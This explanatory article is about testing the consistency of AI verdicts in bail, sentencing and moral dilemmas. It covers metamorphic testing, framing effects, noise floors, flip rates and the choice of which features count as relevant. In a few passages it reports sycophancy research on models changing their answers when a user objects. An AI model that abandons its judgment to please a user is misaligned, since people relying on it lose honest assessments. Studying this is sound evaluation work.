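# Consistency tests for AI judgments in law, ethics and policy

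## Why consistency is tested where no answer key exists

A consistency test checks an AI system's judgments against one another, without an answer key. Researchers use such tests for judgments about moral dilemmas, court cases and policies, where there is no agreed list of right answers. The tester gives the system related cases, records its verdict on each (guilty or not, permissible or not, a sentence length, a rating) and checks whether the verdicts follow a rule about how they should relate.

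Bail is a simple example. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, whether particular defendants should be released on bail while they awaited trial. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, number of prior convictions and juvenile charges. The researchers made the criminal record worse or better without changing the personal details. In a few cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one.

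The model refused the defendant bail on the lighter criminal record and granted it on the heavier one. A longer record is no reason to release someone, so at least one of the two decisions is wrong. A reader can tell this without any view on whether the defendant deserved bail, but can't tell from the pair alone which decision is wrong. Refusing bail both times, granting it both times, or granting it only on the lighter record could each have been correct.

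All of this depends on the rule about criminal records. Earlier studies asked whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because an extra crime on the record might conceivably, past some threshold, lower the true chance of reoffending. Granting bail because of an extra crime would be unfair regardless of the statistics.

### Why the answers are missing

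Ground truth is an independently known correct answer that a tester can check a verdict against. In bail cases, the decision itself often makes that answer impossible to observe. The jail brings detained defendants to court, so nobody learns whether they would have come on their own. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. Taken at face value, these figures would wrongly suggest that the defendants judges trusted least were the most reliable.

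Someone who trains a prediction system on such records has to assume something about whether the detained would have appeared, for example that all of them would have or that none would. Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling these unknown outcomes and found that the choice among them sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of machine-learning model did. The data cannot confirm any of the five. Researchers call the general problem "selective labels", and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice. For example, a bank that turns down a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

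Experts also disagree even when all the facts are known. Appeal courts exist because competent judges reach different conclusions in the same case. Moral judgments vary across individuals, cultures and schools of ethics, so if a panel of annotators labeled dilemmas "right" and "wrong", the labels would partly depend on who was on the panel.

Much of this disagreement comes from a conflict of values. Judges setting bail have to balance the presumption of innocence, personal liberty, public safety and the duty to appear in court. The factors they may consider also vary by jurisdiction. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) notes that many American jurisdictions let judges consider a defendant's threat to the public, while the one it analyzes does not. In policy, a similar conflict arises over how to measure success. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked whether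 people should judge a public health policy by overall mortality, by mortality from disease, or by deaths from the one disease under study. Calculating all three figures would not settle which one to use.

A tester may lack an answer key because an outcome is hidden or because values conflict, and these are different problems. When a defendant is detained before trial, there is a fact about whether they would have come to court, but nobody can observe it. Whether liberty should outweigh safety in a close case may have no single correct answer.

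### The rule behind a consistency test

Fluri and colleagues put the reasoning of the bail example into general form. Let x₁, x₂, … be related cases, y₁, y₂, … their correct answers, and f(x₁), f(x₂), … the model's answers. The tester picks a relation P between cases and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever P holds of the cases, Q must hold of the correct answers. A model is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs,

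P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A consistency test pairs a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q that correct answers must satisfy whenever P holds. In the bail case, P holds when two descriptions match except that the second defendant has the worse record, and Q holds when the second decision is no more lenient than the first. If P holds and the model's answers violate Q, at least one of those answers is incorrect.

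The same form of test applies to quite different subjects. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to one. A chess program should rate a position the same after someone swaps the two players' pieces and mirrors the board. Fluri and colleagues found violations even in Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, and this is some evidence that great skill does not remove inconsistency.

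The argument works only if correct answers exist. Fluri and colleagues state this assumption, writing that the ground truth is unknown, "but it exists". The assumption is safe for a chess position or a defendant's future conduct, but much more contentious for a moral dilemma, where calling a consistency violation an error requires some other justification.

It also needs Q to follow from P without exception. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules they believed had no exceptions, accepting that they would find fewer faults so they could be confident each one was real. Looser rules flag more possible faults, but a person then has to check whether they are real.

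### The ancestor in software testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. A "test oracle" is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is right, and many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed making new test cases from old ones and checking the outputs against each other. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so a program that returns different distances has a bug.

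*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with the sine function. Few people know whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), but because sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check whether the results match. The relation can also be an inequality. For example, a search engine should return at least as many results for one keyword as for that keyword plus another.

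In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to programs that process language. They changed place names in tweets about airlines, which should not change a sentiment rating. They also added insults such as "You are lame", which should not make the rating more positive. Neither test required anyone to label a tweet. One commercial system failed the place-name test on 20.8% of tweets and a test with added negative phrases on 34.6%.

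Equivalence is less certain in language than in mathematics, because the sine identity is a theorem, whereas "these two sentences mean the same" is a judgment that is sometimes wrong. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on three older language models, including GPT-4, with an average failure rate of 18%. Terragni's group examined 937 of the failures by hand and found that only around 62% were real faults. In others, the edit had accidentally changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. Tests in law or ethics have the same problem and also require a judgment about what the law or morality treats as relevant.

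### Three kinds of test

Consistency tests of verdicts differ in what the rule demands:

- An invariance test demands the same verdict after an irrelevant edit, meaning a change that should make no difference. A model that convicts a defendant of theft should still convict after someone rewords the facts.
- A sensitivity test demands that the verdict move in the right way after a relevant edit. A model should not shorten a thief's sentence because the stolen sum has grown.
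- A principle test demands that verdicts agree with a stated principle. A model under instructions to judge acts by their consequences alone should not condemn a harmless lie on the ground that lying is wrong in itself.

Invariance alone is worth little, because a model that convicts everybody is perfectly invariant. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests legal models for both invariance and sensitivity. Its irrelevant edits include changing the defendant's gender or wealth, reordering the facts, and using emotionally loaded wording. Its relevant edits include making an intentional act negligent or adding self-defense. Let f(x) be the model's judgment of the original case x, and let τ(x) be the edited case. After an irrelevant edit, f(τ(x)) must equal f(x). After a relevant edit, f(τ(x)) must equal the correct answer for the edited case.

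That last requirement again depends on an answer key. It suits cases where a criminal code clearly specifies how self-defense affects a charge. Where the law or the ethics is less definite, a tester can instead check only that the verdict doesn't move in the wrong direction, as in the bail example. This weaker rule needs no key, but a model that refuses bail to everyone will pass it.

A principle test deals with moral disagreement by fixing the ethical stance in advance. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to follow one ethical stance and then judged scenarios that differed only minimally. A reader who rejects the stance can still accept the result, because the experiment compares the model's verdicts within that stance with one another.

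### Framing effects in people

People are inconsistent in this way too. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programs to fight a hypothetical disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose A, the certain option.

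A second group of 155 people read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, the certain option, and 78% chose the gamble. Yet A and C are the same program, as are B and D, and the expected number of survivors is 200 under all four.

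There is no agreed answer to whether a government should take the gamble, and either choice is defensible. It is hard to defend a choice that depends on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. Each student saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But 72% chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and only 22% did when they were described as deaths. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched with the wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

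A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by how the same situation or question is worded. Kahneman and Tversky reported that it occurs even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Respondents who were shown their conflicting answers were puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the safe option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky recommended framing a decision in more than one way to see whether the preference holds up. Researchers now run thousands of such tests on language models.

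### How a language model produces a verdict

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The verdict is whatever the finished text contains, and no step in this process looks up how the model decided similar cases for other people.

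Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), so lower temperatures make the most probable token even more likely. If a model gives "yes" a 60% chance and "no" 40% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.4 raises the chance of "yes" to about 73%, and two runs on the same case will still give different answers about 39% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which here is "yes".

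In theory, a model at temperature 0 always gives the same response to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test in which one model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because of traffic on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and a server changes that order with the number of requests it processes together. Once the company's engineers made the order independent of traffic, all 1,000 texts matched. Many models reason at length before they give a verdict, and a small difference early in the reasoning can lead to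 a different conclusion.

If a tester edits a case and the verdict changes, the edit may not be the cause. The bail reversal is an error either way, since one of the two answers had to be wrong, but to attribute it to the worse record, the tester needs to know the noise floor, the rate at which a model gives different answers to identical input. Fluri and colleagues estimated this rate for their forecasting questions by asking the same question four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements they had seen between paraphrases. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study run at temperature 0.4, the researchers gave the model each unedited scenario three times and used the most common verdict as the baseline for judging every edit.

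## Deciding which features should not change a verdict

A changed verdict counts as a fault only if the edit should have made no difference, and someone has to decide that before the test begins. In criminal law, legislators have already made many of these decisions. In ethics, nobody has the authority to make them, and philosophers disagree about whether a general list of irrelevant features is possible.

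### Material facts in law

A criminal code defines each offense by its elements, which are the conduct, harm and state of mind a prosecutor must prove. It also contains defenses, such as self-defense, and factors that raise or lower the sentence, such as an earlier conviction. Facts relevant to any of these are material, and a tester can treat the rest of the case file as immaterial.

Chen and colleagues wrote out this procedure for Chinese criminal law. One of their cases concerns a power-plant worker who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine. In their encoding of the drug-trafficking article, a sale of less than 10 grams without serious circumstances carries up to three years in prison, and a sale of 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. Raising the amount to 12 grams is therefore a relevant edit. Changing the man's workplace from a power plant to a bakery is irrelevant, because no condition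 in the article mentions the seller's employer.

Let E be the set of facts that no legal condition mentions, and let C(x) be the set of clauses that apply to case x. If cases x and x′ differ only in facts in E, then C(x) = C(x′). This follows from the definition of E, so applying the equation correctly depends on identifying which facts belong in E.

Someone also has to read the facts correctly. The judgment in the drug case mentioned the man's previous administrative detentions and compulsory detoxification. The language models that extracted the facts misread these as criminal convictions, and the system then classed him as a repeat offender, which calls for a heavier punishment.

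Which facts are material depends on the charge. A defendant's occupation has no bearing on most thefts, but it can be part of the offense in a bribery case. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests models as judges by swapping details about the people in court cases. It leaves out crimes for which the swapped detail could lawfully affect the judgment, such as accepting bribes when the detail is occupation. The defendant's age is also among the details it swaps, but age can matter legally too. Chen and colleagues' system records whether a defendant is under 18 because Chinese law is more lenient toward minors. Under that rule, changing an age from 19 to 17 could affect the judgment, while changing it from 30 to 40 should not.

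The list of features that should not change a verdict depends on the decision as well as the charge. A job may be a reason to expect a defendant to return to court, for example, but it doesn't make a burglary less serious. In the Bail Reform Act of 1984, the US Congress told federal judges to consider a defendant's employment and family ties when deciding on release before trial. The first federal sentencing guidelines, issued in 1987, described both as "not ordinarily relevant" to whether a judge should depart from the recommended sentence.

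A fact can also predict an outcome without being a permissible ground for a decision. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a forecaster who ignores sex loses some accuracy. The 1987 guidelines nonetheless prohibited the use of sex as a factor in sentencing. But in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a risk score that took sex into account, because this made the score more accurate.

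This approach works best where the law sets precise conditions. A rule that permits "reasonable" force, by contrast, doesn't list the facts that make force reasonable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system leaves out case law and can't fully capture provisions that legislators deliberately left vague.

### Universalizability in ethics

Ethics has no code to consult, and the nearest thing to a general rule is universalizability, which the British philosopher R. M. Hare defended in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). Hare argued that anyone who makes a moral judgment about one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same general features. In his example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a place where creditors may jail their debtors. If B says that he ought to jail A, he has to accept that C ought to jail him, unless he can point to a difference between the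 two debts. The fact that B himself would go to jail doesn't count, because a moral principle may not mention particular individuals.

Universalizability directly supports one invariance test: the verdict should stay the same if different people fill the same roles in the same circumstances. It rules out little else. "Jail every debtor with red hair" passes because it names no individual. Hare replied that anyone who holds such a principle must also accept going to jail if his own hair were red. Most people wouldn't, though Hare admitted that a fanatic might. Universalizability requires some general difference between cases that get different verdicts, but it doesn't settle which differences are good enough, so some critics call the maxim "treat like cases alike" empty.

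### Holism and the additive fallacy

A list of features that should not change a verdict may not hold for every case. Jonathan Dancy, in *Moral Reasons* (1993), argued for holism, the view that a feature can be a reason in one case and no reason, or even an opposite reason, in another. If Ann borrows a book from Ben, she ordinarily has a reason to return it to him. If she then learns that Ben stole it from the library, having borrowed it from him is no longer a reason to return it to him.

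Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) criticizes a related way of arguing, in which philosophers, as they often do, build two cases that differ in a single feature, judge them equally bad, and conclude that the feature never matters in itself. James Rachels had argued this way in 1975 about two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other finds his cousin drowning in the bath and watches him die. Rachels judged the two equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

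The inference assumes that features add up. Suppose the moral weight of an act is

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where each f is a feature and each w its importance. Changing f₁ then has the same effect in every case, so one pair of cases is enough to measure it. Kagan pointed out that features may combine differently. If V = f₁ × f₂, changing f₁ makes no difference when f₂ is zero and a large difference when f₂ is large. Self-defense is a plausible example. Someone under murderous attack may push the attacker into a pit, or may keep quiet and let the attacker fall in, and the difference hardly seems to matter. It may matter a great deal if the person near the pit is an innocent stranger.

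Like Rachels's pair, a consistency test compares two cases that differ in one feature, but a benchmark may apply the same edit to thousands of scenarios. If holists are right, an edit that makes no difference in the scenarios the experts checked may still matter in others. Their opponents reply that a feature always counts the same way once it is described fully, so that having borrowed a book from its *rightful owner* is always a reason to return it. Whichever side is right, a tester can use this reply by writing the relevant condition into the edit, for example "change the occupation unless the charge depends on it".

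### Features that some call bias and others call reasons

Whether emotional detail should change a verdict is contested. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, start from a dilemma in which killing a gang leader is the only way to save some hostages. One edit adds the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help". They count this as morally relevant because such details shift human judgments. But human judgments also shift when, in a group of 600, "200 people will be saved" is reworded as "400 people will die", and few people would call that rewording a reason to change a verdict. A reader who already assumed the hostages were terrified learns nothing new from the screams, though another might say that only the vivid version conveys how bad the terror is.

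Another edit to the same dilemma adds that killing the leader could prevent further crimes by the gang. The original doesn't mention this benefit, so a model that changes its verdict may be responding to new information.

Sauter and Schirmer also change the hostages to "your family". Most people think that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, while a strict utilitarian gives every life the same weight. The right answer may depend on what the model is used for. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system may need to follow the rules whatever these details are, while a personal assistant may need to respond to them.

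The narrator could matter too, though less obviously. A first-person account is testimony from an interested party, so a careful adviser might trust it less than the same story told in the third person. Retelling the story in the third person should leave the verdict unchanged only if the test makes clear that the facts are not in doubt.

Researchers who report "omission bias" in a model as a defect take a side in a dispute over whether acts and omissions should be judged differently. Omission bias is a preference for causing harm by inaction over causing equal or lesser harm by action, and some psychologists list it among the errors of human judgment. But many moral philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and common-law courts generally punish a failure to act only where the person had a duty to act, as a parent does toward a child.

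### Six edits to one bail case

In an invented case, a 30-year-old man is charged with burgling a stranger's house. He has a steady job and one old conviction for theft, and he came to every court date for the theft. A judge must decide whether to release him until trial.

| Edit | Mark | Reason | Who would dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man becomes a woman | Irrelevant | Sex is not a proper ground for detention | Forecasters who want the most accurate prediction of reoffending |
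| The same facts appear in another order | Irrelevant | No fact changes | Almost nobody, unless the new order suggests a different course of events |
| He missed two court dates in the earlier case | Relevant, against release | Bail is meant to secure his return to court | A defense lawyer who can show that the notices went to an old address |
| He lost his job last month | Contested | A job may tie him to the area | Critics who think this penalizes poverty; supporters can cite the 1984 Act |
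| The file describes the homeowner's nightmares since the burglary | Contested | They show the harm done, but have little bearing on whether he will return | Victims' advocates would count them; defense lawyers would not |
| The house belongs to his former partner | Relevant, against release | He may threaten or harm her before the trial | Lawyers in places where judges may consider only the risk of flight |

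The missed court dates illustrate holism. They normally count against release, but they are weak evidence if the man never received the notices. A tester who uses this edit should therefore state in the case that he received them.

For a sentencing decision in the same case, the missed dates would matter much less and the nightmares somewhat more. Even at sentencing, though, whether suffering should count is disputed. The US Supreme Court barred evidence of the harm to a victim's family at death-penalty sentencing hearings in *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), then allowed it in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991). A tester who had relied on *Booth* to mark suffering as irrelevant would have had to change the mark after *Payne*.

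### Checking the edits

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral dilemmas, and took particular care to keep the stories irrelevant to the dilemmas. They removed stories with a moral lesson and stories about extreme events like a death in the family, because bereavement might excuse someone from their usual duties. They also put the word "Later" between story and dilemma to separate the two in time.

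Comparing unpleasant stories with neutral ones is another safeguard, because any added text might change a model's answers. In dilemmas with a clearly preferable action, unpleasant stories lowered the average probability of choosing that action by up to about 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest drop was only a little over 10 points, so the story's mood accounts for much less of the effect than the first figure suggests.

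For paraphrases, a reviewer should instead ask whether anything follows from one version that doesn't follow from the other. "He fled the shop" may look like a harmless variant of "he left the shop", but it implies that he knew he had done something wrong. Software can help only with cruder errors. Sauter and Schirmer neutralized some of their original dilemmas, then checked the results with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The altered dilemmas scored 0.90 on average against their originals, while random pairs scored 0.27. This shows that the dilemmas stayed on the same subject, but a single loaded word like "fled" may barely change such a score.

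Experts can review the edits, though they won't always agree. Hu and colleagues had three legal experts annotate features independently, then discuss any disagreements and vote. If testers settle relevance this way, they should record the vote count, since a two-to-one vote means the experts still disagreed about whether the feature was relevant.

Researchers can then report contested edits separately. Suppose a model changes its verdict after 12 of 100 edits. If 70 of the edits are agreed to be irrelevant and account for 3 of the changes, the flip rate is about 4% for those edits and 30% for the 30 contested ones. Reporting only the overall rate of 12% would hide this difference. A reader who believes that closeness to the victim matters can accept the 4% as a measure of error and disregard the 30%.

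### Judging reasons as well as verdicts

Some researchers would rather move away from verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, 52 compared the models' answers with a reference standard, and only 28 assessed consistency.

Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that pooling their opinions may not produce a coherent standard. In a standard example from law, three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. One judge says yes to both, one says yes only to validity, and one says yes only to the breach. A majority then believes that the contract was valid and a majority believes that the defendant broke it,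 but a majority also believes that the defendant is not liable.

They propose that models should be reasonable, as people in a pluralistic society expect one another to be. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, is consistent across morally similar situations, and makes only reasonable mistakes. Someone still has to decide which features make situations morally similar, but requiring reasons helps. If a model's stated reason for excusing a theft is that the thief was hungry, a tester can check whether hunger also counts in the next case. This works only if the stated reason produced the verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found no paper in their survey that had investigated whether it did.

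Researchers can also grade reasoning directly. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases. Each criterion covers one point, such as whether the answer identifies a particular consideration, and is weighted by importance. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), 13 models wrote such criteria for 500 dilemmas, under instructions not to rely on any explicit moral theory. Because the criteria are specific to each case, this method can accommodate holism better than a general list can, but it still depends on the judgment of whoever writes the criteria.

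### Finding the relevant features in unfiltered text

Test scenarios are usually short, and their writers have already left out most of what doesn't matter. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. They call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation "moral sensitivity".

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from 2024 and early 2025 identify the relevant features of a scenario. The models and a group of laypeople listed the relevant features of 12 published scenarios, and other people compared the lists in pairs without an answer key. Four models did better than the laypeople and none did worse. The researchers then used 12 new scenarios, which had less morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time three models did worse than the laypeople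 and none did better. Professional philosophers did no better than the laypeople either.

The gap was modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35 on a scale where laypeople are at 0. Under the statistical model behind the scale, raters would prefer its list to the laypeople's about 41% of the time (1/(1 + e^0.35)). The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer.

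A larger study by an overlapping team, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), reached a more optimistic conclusion. The team had GPT-5.4 write thousands of scenarios, selected 1,000, and then added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. Some of the added details would have been morally relevant in other circumstances, so the study tests whether models can handle the cases that holists describe. Two experts reviewed a sample of 30 edited scenarios and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

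Eight models listed the relevant features of the scenarios, both without the additions (clean) and with them (noisy). The number of features often changed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning, according to an automatic measure. The method requires no answer key for the noisy scenarios, but it relies on the models' lists for the clean ones being good.

The difference between the two results may come from the scenarios. The larger study favored the clearest examples of each moral theme, so the important features probably stood out even among the noise, whereas the smaller study had toned down the language that would have made them obvious. The automatic measure is also a weak check on omissions, because two long lists can be very similar overall even if one leaves out the feature that should decide the case.

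## Measuring whether verdicts stay the same

After deciding which edits are irrelevant, the tester writes the edited versions, runs the model several times on each, and codes every answer as a verdict. The tester then compares the verdicts across versions and subtracts the disagreement that the model would have shown without any edit.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* applied this procedure to 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 edited versions of each post. Two reviewers checked 100 of these versions and agreed that all kept the core conflict, though 6% had a smaller fault, such as an awkwardly placed sentence. Four other models then chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is no verdict.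 Gemini did not judge the posts because a model may favor text in its own style.

### The flip rate and the noise floor

The simplest measure is the flip rate. If yᵢ is the verdict on case i, yᵢ′ is the verdict on its edited version, and there are N cases, then

flip rate = (number of cases where yᵢ ≠ yᵢ′) / N.

Heavier edits tend to flip more verdicts, so *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) computes the flip rate separately for each level of edit strength.

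A raw flip rate can mislead. Suppose a model answers A on 80% of runs and B on the rest, on both versions of a case. The edit did nothing, but if the tester runs each version once, the two answers will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of such pairs. This is the noise floor. More generally, if the chance of A is p on the original and q on the edited version, single runs disagree with probability

D = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

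If the edit lowers A from 80% to 60%, D is 44%. The 20-point shift raises disagreement by only 12 points, and some of that increase is noise, because a model at 60% disagrees with itself 48% of the time. The two versions have an average noise floor of 40%, and subtracting that from D leaves 4 points. In general, D minus the average of the two noise floors equals (p − q)², so a shift of 5 points leaves only a quarter of a point.

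Comparing majority verdicts removes much of the noise but can hide large shifts. If an edit lowers the share of runs that choose A from 95% to 65%, the majority verdict is still A and the flip rate is zero. A majority of only a few runs is also unreliable. When A's share is 65%, three runs produce a majority for B about 28% of the time.

The noise floor and the flip rate have to be measured with the same kind of comparison. The researchers in the Reddit study compared their baseline, the most common of three verdicts, with a single verdict on each edited version. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the post from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The noise floor averaged 8.3%, so the researchers attributed the flips from small edits largely to noise.

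But the noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, and three runs have more chances to disagree than the flip comparison. If there were only two possible verdicts, noise would cause a third to two-thirds as many flips as the floor implies, or about 3 to 5.5 of the 7.5 points. This estimate is rough because the models had five verdicts to choose from, but the small edits probably had some effect. The point-of-view edits caused far more flips than noise would on either calculation.

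Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, avoid this mismatch. They study whether 11 models change their answers when a user objects. For every conversation, they also run a copy that leaves out only the objection. The effect is the average of rᵢ − cᵢ, where rᵢ is the share of runs on case i that change the verdict with the objection and cᵢ is the share that change it without.

### Self-agreement, entropy and kappa

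Self-agreement is the chance that repeated runs on the same input give the same verdict. If pₖ is the share of runs that give verdict k, two runs match with probability Σ pₖ², which is 68% for the 80/20 model. Some researchers instead count how often three runs are unanimous, which is 52% for the same model, so figures are comparable only for the same number of runs. In the Reddit study, three runs of GPT-4.1 were unanimous on 96.1% of posts, and three runs of DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%.

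Normalized entropy measures how widely the runs spread over the K available verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ.

Normalized entropy is 0 if the verdict is always the same and 1 if all K possible verdicts are equally common. An 80/20 split between two verdicts scores 0.72 when those are the only options, but 0.31 when there are five options.

Entropy is useful for finding fragile cases. The Reddit researchers ran 200 posts 15 times each. They calculated entropy from 14 of the runs and used the remaining one as the baseline for flips, so that one stray answer couldn't raise both figures. The predicted chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. But entropy is a poor measure of an edit's effect, because it stays the same if an edit turns an 80/20 split into 20/80.

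Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose a model convicts in 90% of cases on each version, and the verdicts match in 90% of cases. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²), so κ is only 0.44. The model's own randomness can also lower κ. If the model has an 80% chance of convicting in every case, the verdicts on the two versions match 68% of the time, the same as chance agreement, and κ is zero even though the edit had no effect.

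### Scatter and one-directional shifts

Suppose an edit changes 20 verdicts out of 100. If ten defendants go from guilty to not guilty and ten go the other way, the edit has scattered the verdicts. If all 20 go from not guilty to guilty, it has made the model harsher. The flip rate is 20% in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester needs the average shift,

average shift = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the chances of a guilty verdict before and after the edit. For ratings or sentences, the tester averages the differences in the same way. Here the shift is zero in the first case and 20 points in the second. It can't replace the flip rate, because it misses scatter entirely.

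*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts verdict flips in each direction and uses a binomial test to check whether chance could explain any imbalance. If both directions are equally likely, 20 flips would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time, and 20 to 0 about twice in a million times.

This test also fails if the tester treats the two versions differently. If the tester takes the majority of three runs for the original but only one run for the edited version, the 80/20 model would appear to switch from A to B in 18% of cases and from B to A in 8%, even though the edit had no effect. Huang and Zhang saw a similar effect when they started a conversation from a model's own less common answer. Nine of ten models often went back to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said.

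For prison sentences, Hu and colleagues use a paired regression:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = case effect + α × edited feature + error.

The case effect is a separate constant for each case, so the regression compares versions of the same case rather than different cases. α is the average shift, and a value of 0.05 means roughly 5% more prison time. Hu and colleagues cluster the errors by case so that they don't count several versions of one case as independent evidence.

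In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers about just 20 dilemmas. The experiment also separates the effect of the options' order from that of their wording. Huang calculates margins of error by resampling the dilemmas, not the answers, since more answers would make the results for these dilemmas more precise without showing whether they hold for others.

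Testing many features produces false alarms. Hu and colleagues tested 96 feature values on each model, and at a significance threshold of 0.1, chance alone would make about ten of them look significant. They calculated how likely they were to get as many significant results as they did by chance. This calculation assumes the tests are independent, which isn't quite true because several values of one feature share a comparison group. It also can't show which results are real.

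The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects individual results. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most (k/m) × 0.05, and accepts the first k results. On average, no more than 5% of accepted results should be false alarms.

Hu and colleagues found fewer significant biases in the models that were more inconsistent, and suggest that randomness was hiding biases in those models. A model may therefore look less biased just because its verdicts are more erratic.

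Researchers often standardize a shift by dividing it by its spread across cases. If a model moves every case by the same tiny amount, that spread is almost zero, so the standardized effect is huge. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swapped details such as gender in the profiles of 100 people whose survey answers a model was simulating. Noise alone gave a standardized effect of about 0.09. Because uniform shifts can inflate this measure, the study also reports the shift relative to the spread of real people's answers.

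The average shift also depends on the choice of cases, and a set of easy cases can understate how easily a model is swayed. On the logistic curve that Huang fits to the answers, a push that raises a verdict's probability from 50% to 73% would raise it from 98% to only 99.3%. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on cases where a model was nearly evenly split than on cases where all 21 preliminary runs agreed.

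### The judge who always convicts

The flip rate, self-agreement and the average shift can't identify a judge who convicts everyone. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two numbers together: S, the share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R, the share of relevant edits after which it changes. The judge who always convicts scores S = 1 and R = 0. One who changes the verdict after every edit scores S = 0 and R = 1, and one who tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both.

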